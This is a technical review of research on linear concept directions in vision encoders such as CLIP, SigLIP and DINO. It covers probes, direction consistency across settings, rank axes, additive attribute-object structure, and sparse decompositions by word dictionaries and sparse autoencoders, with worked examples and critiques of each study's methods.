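A researcher with labelled images can find a concept direction in an encoder's vectors without using text, then test it on held-out images. Researchers have mostly done this with one vector per image, taken from the class token or averaged over tokens. The main studies did not also fit directions to individual patch tokens, so they can show that global vectors contain concept directions and how consistent those directions are, but not that the directions are easier to find there than in patch tokens.

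### Separable classes and shared directions

A probe that separates images with a concept from images without it shows less than it may seem to. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish separability from two stricter properties. Take two images $x$ and $x'$ that differ in only one respect, for instance two objects instead of three, and let φ be the encoder. The concept has a consistent direction $v$ if every such pair satisfies

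$$\phi(x')-\phi(x)=\alpha\,v ,$$

where the distance α can vary from pair to pair. The concept is additive if α is also the same for every pair.

A probe can separate two concepts even when the change from one to the other has no consistent direction. Suppose a two-dimensional encoder places every handwritten "2" at (5, −5) and every hand with two raised fingers at (−5, 5). Going from two to three moves the digits by (2, 1), (2, 0) or (2, −1), and the hands by (1, 2), (0, 2) or (−1, 2). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every "two" a score of 0 and every "three" a score of at least 1, so it classifies all the images correctly. But the average change is (2, 0) for digits and (0, 2) for hands, and these are at right angles. Adding the digit direction to a hand with two fingers gives (−3, 5), which the probe classifies as "three" even though the hands with three fingers centre on (−5, 7).

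A probe needs only a positive dot product with each change, which is easy to achieve in hundreds of dimensions. If a concept has a different direction in each of four settings, and these directions are orthogonal and equally long, their sum has a cosine of 0.5 with each. One probe along that sum can detect the concept in all four settings, provided the settings themselves don't differ much along it.

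### From two to three in digits, hands, dots and spheres

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether encoders represent a given change as the same direction across visually unrelated settings, which they call regimes. For the change from two to three, the settings were handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and rendered spheres, with 100 images per number in each. For dog to horse, they used four visual styles, including photographs and sketches, and for young to old, they used faces and hands. The other seven changes came from MIT-States, a dataset of things in different states, such as clean and dirty kitchens or carpets. Each of these changes had four to ten settings, with 30 images per state in each.

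The 46 encoders included 12 CLIP models, three SigLIP models (one of them a SigLIP 2), nine from the DINO family and seven trained by masked image modelling, which means predicting hidden parts of an image. Most of the others were trained on class labels. All the measurements used global features, which were the class token for vision transformers and average-pooled features for convolutional networks. SigLIP has no class token. Its results probably use the attention-pooled vector, because the SigLIP models came from the OpenCLIP library, whose image encoder normally returns that vector. Sonthalia and colleagues don't state which SigLIP vector they used, or whether they took CLIP's class token before or after the projection into the shared space. This matters because the projection can change angles, which make up the study's main measure.

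Two photographs rarely differ in only one concept, so the researchers built approximate pairs. Within one setting S, they paired the n vectors for "two" with the n vectors for "three" so that the sum of the distances was as small as possible. Write $\Delta_k$ for the difference between the two vectors in pair k. They left out one pair at a time, averaged the other differences, and measured the cosine between the average and the difference they had left out:

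$$\hat v_{-k}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\Delta_j,\qquad \mathrm{DC}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\left(\Delta_k,\hat v_{-k}\right).$$

This is called direction consistency (DC). For the digits in the example above, the differences are (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Leaving out the first gives an average of (2, −0.5), and the cosine between that average and the first difference is 0.76. Leaving out the second gives a cosine of 1, and leaving out the third gives 0.76 again, so DC, the mean of the three cosines, is 0.84. The hands also have a DC of 0.84.

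To test transfer, they took the average difference $\hat v_S$ from one setting and compared it with the individual differences in another:

$$\mathrm{DC}(S,S')=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{t=1}^{n'}\cos\left(\Delta'_t,\hat v_S\right).$$

In the example, the digit direction's cosines with the changes in the hands are 0.45, 0 and −0.45, which average to 0. The concept is perfectly separable and is fairly consistent within each setting, but it is not shared between settings. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity.

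The baseline used random pairs of images from the whole pool for that concept in place of the pairs under test. A score counted as detectable if it exceeded the baseline in a one-sided t-test with p below 0.05/m², where m is the number of settings.

| Change | Detectable within a setting (%) | Detectable across settings (%) | Kendall's τ between the two across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog → horse | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.89 |
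| young → old | 100.0 | 94.6 | 0.53 |
| foggy → sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 | 0.77 |
| ancient → modern | 100.0 | 81.7 | 0.57 |
| bright → dark | 99.5 | 77.2 | 0.79 |
| ripe → unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 | 0.38 |
| clean → dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 | 0.59 |
| two → three | 100.0 | 46.9 | 0.68 |
| cooked → raw | 97.8 | 44.7 | 0.51 |
| dry → wet | 97.8 | 18.3 | 0.52 |
| All tests | 99.1 | 52.2 | |

The 99.1% is weaker evidence than it appears. Each image belongs to exactly one pair, so the average difference equals the difference between the two class means, however the images are paired. The within-setting test will therefore usually succeed when the class means are far apart relative to the scatter within each class. Almost any visible difference between the two sets of images would separate the means in this way, even one unrelated to the concept.

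The cross-setting result is more informative, though the overall figure of 52.2% gives more weight to concepts with many settings, because they contribute more pairs. The simple average across the ten concepts is 67%. The MIT-States tests also had fewer images than the others, and the threshold became stricter with more settings, so some of their failures may reflect low statistical power. Low power can't explain the result for "two to three", which failed more than half its tests with 100 images per number. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the visual cue matters. A horse keeps its shape in a sketch, and wrinkles look similar on faces and hands, but a handwritten "3" doesn't look like three fingers.

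They also published the scores of five representative models for two of the changes. Each change has 12 ordered pairs of settings.

| Model | two → three: pairs without detectable transfer | two → three: detectable scores | clean → dirty: pairs without detectable transfer | clean → dirty: detectable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 8 | 0.03–0.05 | 11 | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 6 | 0.08–0.12 | 7 | 0.10–0.21 |
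| MAE (masked images) | 10 | 0.30–0.34 | 5 | 0.16–0.61 |
| CLIP | 0 | 0.08–0.29 | 1 | 0.09–0.25 |
| SigLIP | 0 | 0.17–0.54 | 1 | 0.13–0.28 |

For the direction from two to three, the share of pairs of settings without detectable transfer is 0.67 in the supervised ViT and 0 in CLIP and SigLIP. In DINOv3 and MAE, handwritten digits share no detectable direction with any other setting. These results are consistent with text helping transfer, since captions may use the word "three" for a digit, a hand and a group of balls. But the models also differ in their training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

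The number of detectable pairs can be misleading. MAE has the fewest for the change from two to three, but its two pairs, from dots to spheres and from spheres to dots, score higher than the same pairs in CLIP. Its score from dirty rooms to dirty kitchens is 0.61, more than twice SigLIP's best score for cleanliness. MAE seems to have strong directions that only some settings share.

Directions from two settings can overlap detectably and still be far from identical. If each difference in the target setting is the average change plus scatter unrelated to the source direction, the cross-setting score is roughly the target's own consistency times the cosine between the two average directions. For digits to fingers in CLIP, that gives a cosine of 0.26/0.74 = 0.35, an angle of about 70 degrees, and fingers to digits gives the same value (0.23/0.66). For dots and spheres, the cosine is about 0.4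 in CLIP and 0.7 in SigLIP. CLIP's fragmentation score of 0 therefore means that its four directions for "one more than two" overlap measurably, even though they are still quite different.

This relation also weakens another of the study's findings. Models with more consistent directions within settings also had more consistent directions across settings, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.89 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings). Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as a trend towards concepts that don't depend on the setting. But less scatter would raise both scores even if the angle between the average directions stayed the same, so some of the correlation follows from how the scores are defined. Comparing those angles across models would be more convincing.

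In a separate test, the researchers used a direction from one setting to classify images from another, setting the threshold with five labelled images per class from the new setting. For the three changes they plotted, accuracy rose with cross-setting consistency (τ of 0.77, 0.66 and 0.53), so the consistency scores are useful for judging how well a direction transfers. Their comparison of training methods is harder to interpret, because four of the seven "masked image" models are BEiT checkpoints whose names indicate that they were later fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

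### Attributes that come in degrees

Age and crowd size vary gradually, whereas counting and cleanliness were treated as jumps between two values. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether one direction can sort images by a gradual attribute. They used seven encoders and nine datasets, covering age, crowd size, three head-pose angles, aesthetic ratings and the decade of a photograph. They found each direction, which they call a rank axis, by fitting a linear regression from image vectors to labels. They then scored new images along the axis and measured Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the scores and the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

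Sonthalia and colleagues used one vector per image. For CLIP ViT-B/32, that vector has 512 dimensions, the same number as the projected class token. They don't state how they obtained the vectors for DINOv2.

The correlation for age on the Adience dataset averaged 0.86 across the encoders, compared with 0.27 for the same architectures with random weights. A small MLP on the same vectors reached only 0.88, so a single dot product captured nearly all the age information that the MLP could extract. Retraining the whole encoder raised the correlation to 0.91. Random weights scored higher on some other attributes, with 0.41 for head pitch (nodding) and 0.44 for aesthetic ratings on the KonIQ-10k dataset, so a correlation is hard to interpret without this baseline.

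The encoders also differed on head pose. For yaw (turning the head left or right), DINOv2 scored 0.80 and the best CLIP model scored 0.44. For roll (tilting the head towards a shoulder), DINOv2 scored 0.51 and no CLIP model exceeded 0.09. The gap on roll is unsurprising, because CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and captions seldom mention head tilt. CLIP was better on age, aesthetics and decade. A global vector can have an orderly direction for one attribute and almost none for another in the same photographs.

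DINOv2's result for pitch shows that an attribute can be encoded without being encoded linearly. Linear regression reached 0.72, while the MLP reached 0.99 from the same vectors. For an attribute like this, a low linear-probe score is a poor measure of how much information about it the vector contains.

Finding an axis sometimes took very little data. The researchers subtracted the vector of one image at the low end of the scale from that of one at the high end, and on Adience this difference sorted new faces by age with a correlation of about 0.75. Ordinary regression on age labels scored close to zero with the same amount of data. Text prompts were a less reliable way to find an axis. The researchers tried 100 pairs of prompts for CLIP, such as descriptions of the two ends of a scale, and used the difference between each pair's text vectors. The best pair scored 0.78 on Adience, compared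 with 0.92 for labelled images. For the decade of a photograph, the best pair scored 0.45, compared with 0.79 for labelled images.

Rank axes also transferred between datasets, even though the angles between them were large. An age axis fitted to Adience scored 0.68 on UTKFace, another set of faces, compared with 0.81 for an axis fitted to UTKFace itself. The cosine between the two axes was 0.36. Sonthalia and colleagues take this as evidence that a "universal" age axis exists but was captured imperfectly, because 0.36 is higher than random directions in so many dimensions would typically give.

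There is a further reason why the axes can rank images similarly while pointing in different directions. If the vectors in a dataset have covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the scores along axes $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2)}} .$$

The correlation between two directions' scores equals their cosine only if the data vary equally in all directions. For example, if the data have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83, because nearly all the variation is along the first coordinate, on which they agree. A low cosine between two regression or probe directions is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things.

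The same effect can make unrelated attributes look related. Sonthalia and colleagues fitted an axis to the aesthetic ratings of the AVA dataset, and it ordered a set of Shanghai street photographs by crowd size with a correlation of 0.49. An axis fitted to crowd sizes in those photographs reached only 0.39 on a second crowd dataset. Yet the aesthetic and crowd axes were almost at right angles (cosine 0.08). Presumably crowded and empty streets also differ in composition or image quality, and the aesthetic axis responds to those differences.

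### Adding an attribute to an object

If concepts were additive, the vector for a wet dog would be a common starting point plus one vector for "wet" and one for "dog". Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, worked out what this requires and how to find the closest additive fit. For every combination of attribute a and object o, the fit is

$$\tilde u_{a,o}=u_0+u_a+u_o ,$$

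where $u_0$ is the average over all combinations. To get $u_a$, average the vectors for attribute a over all objects and subtract $u_0$; for $u_o$, average over attributes instead. They call the resulting vectors "ideal words", because the vector for "green" comes from how the word combines with many nouns, not from the word by itself.

Trager and colleagues mostly measured CLIP's text vectors. For phrases built from MIT-States, the distance to the additive fit averaged 0.23, compared with 0.78 between pairs of phrases. For UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. They define these as squared distances, but their figures for an untrained encoder on the shoe phrases, 0.10 and 0.14, can't both be mean squared distances, because the first could then be at most about half the second. The numbers are better read as a sign of a fairly close fit than as a share of variance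 explained.

The untrained encoder also produced roughly additive vectors for phrases that share words, so part of the structure comes from the wording. The pattern appeared only after training for groups such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no words. It was weaker for idioms such as "cold shoulder", as expected, because their meaning doesn't follow from the meanings of their words.

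CLIP's training objective treats the dot product of a text vector $u$ and an image vector $v$ as a log-probability, up to a constant. If the text vectors are additive, this dot product splits into $u_0\cdot v+u_a\cdot v+u_o\cdot v$. For a given photograph, the ratio between the probabilities of "red" and "blue" is then the same whether the noun is "car" or "house". Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image vectors span the space, this independence also implies that the text vectors are additive.

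Trager and colleagues also applied the additive fit to image tasks, including classifying MIT-States images with 360 ideal words instead of 28,175 whole-phrase vectors. Accuracy rose from 16.2% to 21.4% on attributes and from 47.8% to 50.8% on objects. On the shoe images, however, accuracy on the full attribute-object pair fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

In another, they searched for photographs of a particular garment using a description and five example images. They took the text vector for, say, "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the average image vector of shirts, and added the average image vector of the five examples. This scored 37.0 out of 100 on a retrieval measure, compared with 17.6 for text alone and 28.4 for an earlier method that learned a new token for each garment. Without the subtraction, the score was 22.1. Subtracting removes whatever all image vectors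 have in common, including their offset from text vectors, and leaves a difference that can be used in either modality. This result is the most direct evidence in the study that differences between global image vectors carry over from one context to another.

*Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) examined whether CLIP's image vectors are additive. According to Sonthalia and colleagues (2026), it found that they approximately are after projection onto a tangent space, a flat space that touches the sphere of unit vectors at one point. The projection is useful because adding the same vector to two points on a sphere generally moves at least one of them off the sphere. The paper on two and three instead tested directions in the original space, and required only that changes point the same way.

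Sonthalia and colleagues cite *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) for the finding that this structure emerges from diverse training data. The number of dimensions needed suggests a reason. By a result of Trager and colleagues, an additive code for the 115 attributes and 245 objects of MIT-States spans at most 1 + 114 + 244 = 359 dimensions, while separate, independent directions for every combination would need 28,175. If the training images showed each attribute on only one kind of object, an encoder could represent "wet dog" as a single concept without using extra dimensions. The additive code starts to save dimensions once attributes appear on many objects.

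The rankability researchers conjecture that an attribute is easier to rank when the training data contain more variation in it, which might also explain the differences between attributes in their study. They didn't test this, and comparing the 46 encoders in the later study can't settle it either, because the encoders differ in data, loss and size at once. Images of single objects also provide no evidence about binding.

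### Sex and age in gorillas, and labels that follow the context

Concept directions also appear in encoders that learn to recognise individual animals. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a DINOv3-Base model fine-tuned to place photographs of the same gorilla close together and those of different gorillas further apart. The fine-tuning used no labels for sex or age. Their dataset has 45,232 images of known Western lowland gorillas, and they tested the probes on 33 individuals excluded from both the fine-tuning and the probe training.

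At each layer, Nolting and colleagues averaged all 201 tokens, including the class token and the registers. The class token is only one of the 201, so the results mostly concern averaged patch tokens rather than the class token, which DINOv3's image-level loss trains. They report that the choice of tokens to average made no difference to the probes, but they give no figures. This comparison is also between averages, so it doesn't show how a global vector differs from single tokens.

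The best probe for sex reached an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that it would rank a random image from one sex above a random image from the other 91% of the time. The probe for age (adult or not) reached 0.89. Both probes separated the training images perfectly, which again shows why probes must be judged on individuals they weren't trained on. The probe for sex still worked well in the middle and late layers when trained on one image per gorilla, 46 in all.

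The difference of class means did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 for sex. The study of two and three also used differences of means as its directions. A probe's direction, which compensates for scatter, might transfer between settings when a difference of means doesn't, so the 52.2% could understate how much the settings share.

Sex was about as separable in the original DINOv3 as in the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning didn't create the directions. But the probe directions in the two models became less similar with depth, with their cosine similarity falling from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Probes from one model worked on the other through most layers but got worse near the output. A researcher who fine-tunes an encoder therefore can't assume that an old direction in the final layer still works.

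Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the sex direction. They added it to every token at a middle layer and looked up the most similar other gorillas. At a moderate strength, 24% of the images switched from a same-sex match to an opposite-sex one, compared with under 4% for random directions. The direction affects recognition, though the test can't show that it represents only sex. Maps of the pixels the probe relied on often highlighted the infant when a female was nursing. An infant is a reasonable clue that a gorilla is female, but relying on it would mislead the probe about a female without one.

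The problem is worse in a dataset of 13 polar bears, where two of the zoos have only females. A probe can therefore learn to recognise the enclosure instead of the bear. Holding out one bear at a time doesn't reveal this, because other females in the same enclosure remain in the training set.

The effect is simple to calculate. Let a bear's sex add $+v$ or $-v$ to the image vector and its enclosure add $+u$ or $-u$. Let u be at right angles to v and three times as long, as it might be if the background fills most of the image. If all the females live in one enclosure and all the males in the other, every female is at $v+u$ and every male at $-v-u$. The difference of means points along $v+u$ and separates the two groups perfectly. But a female photographed in the males' enclosure scores

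$$(v+u)\cdot(v-u)=1-9=-8 ,$$

well on the male side.

Suppose instead that 10% of the bears of each sex live in the other enclosure. The difference of means now points along $v+0.8u$, and the score for a female in the other enclosure is still −6.2. A linear probe could do better, because any large weight on the enclosure would increase its loss on these exceptions, and $v$ alone separates all the bears. Without exceptions in the data, neither method can distinguish sex from enclosure.

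Holding out whole zoos is a better test. The polar bear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in this test, but its held-out set contained only two individuals, and Nolting and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

Another remedy is to balance the contexts when constructing the direction. Trager and colleagues did this with text on Waterbirds by combining each bird label with every background description and averaging the results, so that both labels had the same mixture of backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. The same averaging works with images if each context contains both classes, which the two all-female zoos do not. It also removes only the effects of labelled contexts.

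## Concepts learned without labels from global embeddings

Sparse decomposition needs no labelled images. It writes each image vector as a sum of a few directions, which can be the text vectors of ordinary words or entries in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. Most of the studies below use the global vectors of CLIP and similar models, because a text encoder makes it easy to name a direction. These studies did not train a matching dictionary on the same model's patch tokens, so they don't establish whether patch tokens offer more than global vectors.

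### A photograph as a weighted list of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed dictionary of 15,000 text vectors, one for each of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. The image vectors came from an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, whose shared image-text space has 512 dimensions.

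The modality gap makes it hard to build an image vector directly from text vectors. On COCO, Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between pairs of images and between pairs of captions, but close to zero between images and captions. For unit vectors drawn independently, the average similarity equals the squared length of their mean, so the mean image vector has a length of about √0.3 ≈ 0.55. The mean caption vector is about the same length and roughly perpendicular to it. A sum of text vectors with positive weights therefore tends to have a large component along the text mean and a small one along the image mean, whatever the picture shows.

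SpLiCE subtracts both means first. Write σ for scaling to length one, $x$ for the image vector and $g(t_j)$ for the text vector of the word $t_j$. Then

$$z=\sigma(x-\mu_{\text{img}}),\qquad c_j=\sigma\big(g(t_j)-\mu_{\text{text}}\big),$$

where the image mean comes from COCO photographs and the text mean from the vocabulary. The weights of the words solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\Big\lVert \sum_j w_j c_j - z\Big\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j .$$

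Adding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to the resulting sum and rescaling gives a vector that can replace the original. The weights can't be negative, because few concepts have a meaningful opposite and CLIP doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dictionary has three entries. A photograph of a dog on a beach has a similarity of 0.70 with "dog", 0.58 with "puppy" and 0.50 with "beach". "Dog" and "puppy" have a similarity of 0.8 with each other, and "beach" is at right angles to both. With λ = 0.2, "dog" gets a weight of 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.5 and "beach" gets 0.50 − 0.2 = 0.3. The "dog" term accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the photograph's 0.58 similarity with "puppy". The remaining 0.18 is below λ, so "puppy" gets a weight of zero. The sum 0.5 dog + 0.3 beach has a cosine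 of 0.86 with the image vector.

"Puppy" gets a weight of zero even though the photograph is more similar to "puppy" than to "beach". A SpLiCE weight is therefore not a concept score, and a concept with a weight of zero may still be present. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate the decompositions, and they suggest that a noun such as "lemon" can stand in for both "yellow" and "fruit". If so, searching for yellow things by their weight on "yellow" would miss lemons.

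Replacing each image vector with a sum of 20 to 35 words had the following cost in zero-shot accuracy.

| Dataset | Original CLIP vector | SpLiCE, 20–35 words |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched the original on ImageNet (0.552) and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-100 (0.768 against 0.750). But an image then has as many non-zero weights as its vector has dimensions, so the description is no longer sparse and the result only tests the vocabulary's coverage.

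The rebuilt vectors classify well but are not close to the originals. The vocabulary often reconstructed the originals no better, by cosine similarity, than a dictionary of random directions did. Bhalla and colleagues infer that CLIP's vectors also contain non-semantic information, which a decomposition into words should leave out. Zero-shot accuracy is weak support for this, because it depends only on dot products between image vectors and the text vectors of class names. A decomposition can drop anything at right angles to those text vectors without losing accuracy, including properties people would consider meaningful, such as the tilt of a head.

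A fixed vocabulary also limits what the method can express. Many ImageNet classes are species with no common one- or two-word name, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably. For images of kimonos, "doll" was among the seven strongest concepts, although every image showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or its training captions. That is plausible, but "doll" might also have received weight because the vocabulary has no better word for part of the vector.

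Other surprising words accurately described the dataset, which makes SpLiCE useful for auditing image collections. SpLiCE assigned a large weight to "lilac flowers" for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the butterfly photographs in the validation set contain purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and at least 70 of the 600 images in that class show women in swimwear, in underwear or partly undressed.

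The researchers tested whether the weight on a word matched the information the word names by setting the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

The approach assumes that CLIP represents a scene roughly as a sum of its contents. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a blank image. The best fit to the combined image's vector was 0.48 times one photograph's vector plus 0.45 times the other's, with a cosine of 0.76. If all similarities between unrelated images were 0.3, the best fit from two unrelated photographs would have a cosine of about 0.37, so the result is well above what the image mean alone could produce. Still, about 42% (1 − 0.76²) of the combined vector's squared length lies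 outside the span of the two photographs' vectors. Some of that may come from the blank background or the photographs' smaller size, and some may represent their arrangement, which a sum of contents would not capture.

### Learned directions and the names they get

A sparse autoencoder can learn directions for which no word exists. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, first trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings and only then looked for names. The name of the direction $n_j$ is the vocabulary word whose text vector is closest to it:

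$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{t}\;\cos\big(n_j,\,g(t)\big).$$

They used the named features as a concept bottleneck, a layer of readable concepts on which a simple classifier bases its decisions.

This rule names every direction, even when no word matches it well. It can also choose a word that is too general or too specific. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, note that "mammal" may be close to both a "cat" direction and a "dog" direction. They used the rule but added checks. A word had to have a cosine above 0.42 with its direction and be at least twice as close as the next word, and each direction could keep only one concept. They also inspected the top matches by hand.

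Their SAE, called a Matryoshka SAE, addresses a weakness of the Top-K SAE, which uses the same number of directions for a plain wall as for a crowded market. During training, it rebuilds each vector several times, using the $k_1 < k_2 < \dots$ largest activations, and adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{k_i}\rVert^2 .$$

The 64 largest activations are also among the 128 largest, so the strongest few must approximate the vector by themselves, while weaker ones add detail. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for small $k_i$. After training, the model can use as many directions as an image activates.

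Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the SAEs on 768-dimensional pooled vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14 and tested them on ImageNet. The smallest dictionaries had 6,144 directions. In the table below, the number of active directions is calculated from the reported share of zeros, except for the Top-K models, where k sets it.

| SAE | Active directions per image | Unexplained variance | Directions that passed every naming check |
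|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty (λ = 0.003) | about 2,160 | 0.004 | 29 |
| Top-K, k = 64 | at most 64 | 0.172 | 238 |
| Top-K, k = 256 | at most 256 | 0.011 | 134 |
| Matryoshka, larger weights for small k | about 1,050 | 0.007 | 140 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.002 | 125 |

The Matryoshka reconstructions have a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with the originals, and Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the balance between accuracy and sparsity as the best available. However, both models use over 1,000 active directions to reconstruct a 768-dimensional vector. Any such vector can be written exactly as a weighted sum of 768 independent directions, so near-perfect reconstruction here is not evidence that CLIP represents images with a few concepts. The Top-K model with k = 256 is more informative because it explains 98.9% of the variance with a third as many directions as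 dimensions. The reported 95% zeros for k = 64 would mean about 307 active directions, but that model allows at most 64, so the reported zeros understate the sparsity of the Top-K models.

The nested training makes one dictionary usable at several levels of sparsity. The researchers varied how many of the strongest activations they kept. With very few, the Matryoshka model did slightly worse than a Top-K model with k = 32, but it kept improving as they added more, while the Top-K model levelled off soon after 32.

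The paper's more than 120 verified concepts make up about 2% of the dictionary. This is probably an undercount, because the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a good direction for blue can't be twice as close to one of them as to the next. The count also depends on whether one subtracts the SAE's bias, a vector that the encoder subtracts from every input, from the text vectors too. *Discover-then-Name* does this, but here it gave top similarities of only about 0.15 to 0.2, so nothing would have passed the threshold of 0.42. Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't subtract it from the text vectors, because the higher scores agreed better with their own inspection. Over 95% of the words had the same best direction either way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute similarity.

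They then used named directions to look for bias in a classifier. They trained a single layer on CLIP vectors to label faces from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, as male or female. Raising the activation of "bearded" or "glasses" and rebuilding the vector pushed the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female.

If the classifier is a single layer with weights $v$, adding $\alpha n_j$ to the vector changes the raw score by $\alpha\,v\cdot n_j$. This change is the same for every photograph unless a later step rescales the vector, so the test mostly measures the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction named "blonde". If that direction also partly encodes "woman", the prediction will shift even if the classifier doesn't use hair colour.

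Sparsity constraints can lead SAEs to learn such mixed directions. Let the orthogonal unit vectors $a$ and $b$ represent butterflies and purple flowers, and let a photograph of both have the vector $a+b$. Separate directions reconstruct it with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. The merged direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it equally well with one activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, so a penalty on total activation favours the merged direction. In a Top-K SAE, the merged direction also uses only one of the k allowed activations instead of two.

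Enlarging the dictionary doesn't remove this incentive. With room for all three directions, the SAE can use $a$ for butterflies on bare leaves and the merged direction for butterflies on flowers. The feature that seems to represent "butterfly", judging by its top images, would then stay at zero for many butterflies. A linear probe trained on labelled butterflies, some with flowers and some without, avoids this problem.

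### Which directions return when training is repeated

If a direction reflects the encoder rather than accidents of SAE training, a second training run should find it again. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) tested this as part of a study of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an Apple encoder trained to predict image patches and text in sequence. The study used 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from the space that images and text share, so it covers only global vectors.

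They first compared several kinds of SAE with semi-NMF, an older method that also represents vectors as sums of directions with non-negative weights. At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings of all four models more accurately than semi-NMF. BatchTopK was slightly better than the other SAEs. It keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so a complicated image can use more directions than a simple one.

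For the stability test, they trained five BatchTopK SAEs with different random seeds on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, with 4,096 directions each. They paired the directions $n_i$ of one dictionary with the directions $n'_{\pi(i)}$ of another so that the total similarity was as high as possible:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c} n_i\cdot n'_{\pi(i)} ,$$

where c is the number of directions and π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Identical dictionaries would score 1.

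The average stability score was only 0.16, but most directions contribute little to the reconstructions. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a direction's energy as its average activation over the dataset, and the 512 directions with the most energy account for about 99% of the total. When they compared only those 512 from each run, stability was 0.92. The two figures imply that the other 3,584 directions match with an average similarity of at most (4,096 × 0.16 − 512 × 0.92)/3,584 ≈ 0.05, which is no better than random unit vectors in a space of this size.

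The frequent directions also seem to depend little on the training mixture. When the researchers varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5, the number of directions specific to images or to captions changed, but similar high-energy directions appeared each time. This evidence comes from two-dimensional maps, so it is less precise than the result for random seeds.

A frequent concept such as "red" or "two women" is therefore likely to reappear in a new dictionary. Rare directions, such as those the researchers found for yaks and Valentine's hearts, can be just as easy to understand but might not appear in another run. An SAE minimises average reconstruction error, and a yak direction lowers that average very little on a dataset with few yaks. A researcher who needs a direction for a rare concept would do better to collect examples of it and fit a probe. Even a direction that appears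 in every run may combine several concepts. If many photographs show women in pairs, every run may find the same "two women" direction without separating the number from the people.

### Image directions and caption directions

CLIP trains an image and its caption to have similar vectors, so we might expect one "surfboard" direction to serve both. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a modality score, the share of a direction's average activation that comes from images:

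$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[f_i]} .$$

A direction that activates only for images scores 1, one that activates only for captions scores 0, and a shared direction scores about 0.5. In all four models, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, with a minority near 0.5. Almost all the energy is in directions that respond to one modality, so weighting directions by their energy makes the split sharper.

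Some of this split probably comes from the modality gap. Papadimitriou and colleagues scaled the embeddings to length one but do not describe centring images and captions separately, and their reconstruction has no constant term. The active directions must therefore reconstruct the mean image embedding for every image and the mean caption embedding for every caption. Directions that do this would have high energy and respond to only one modality.

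The mean doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers also used each direction as a classifier, testing how well its dot product separates images from captions. Many high-energy directions were nearly perfect. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, were close to chance, which means they are nearly orthogonal to the difference between modalities. Even so, many of these activated for only one modality.

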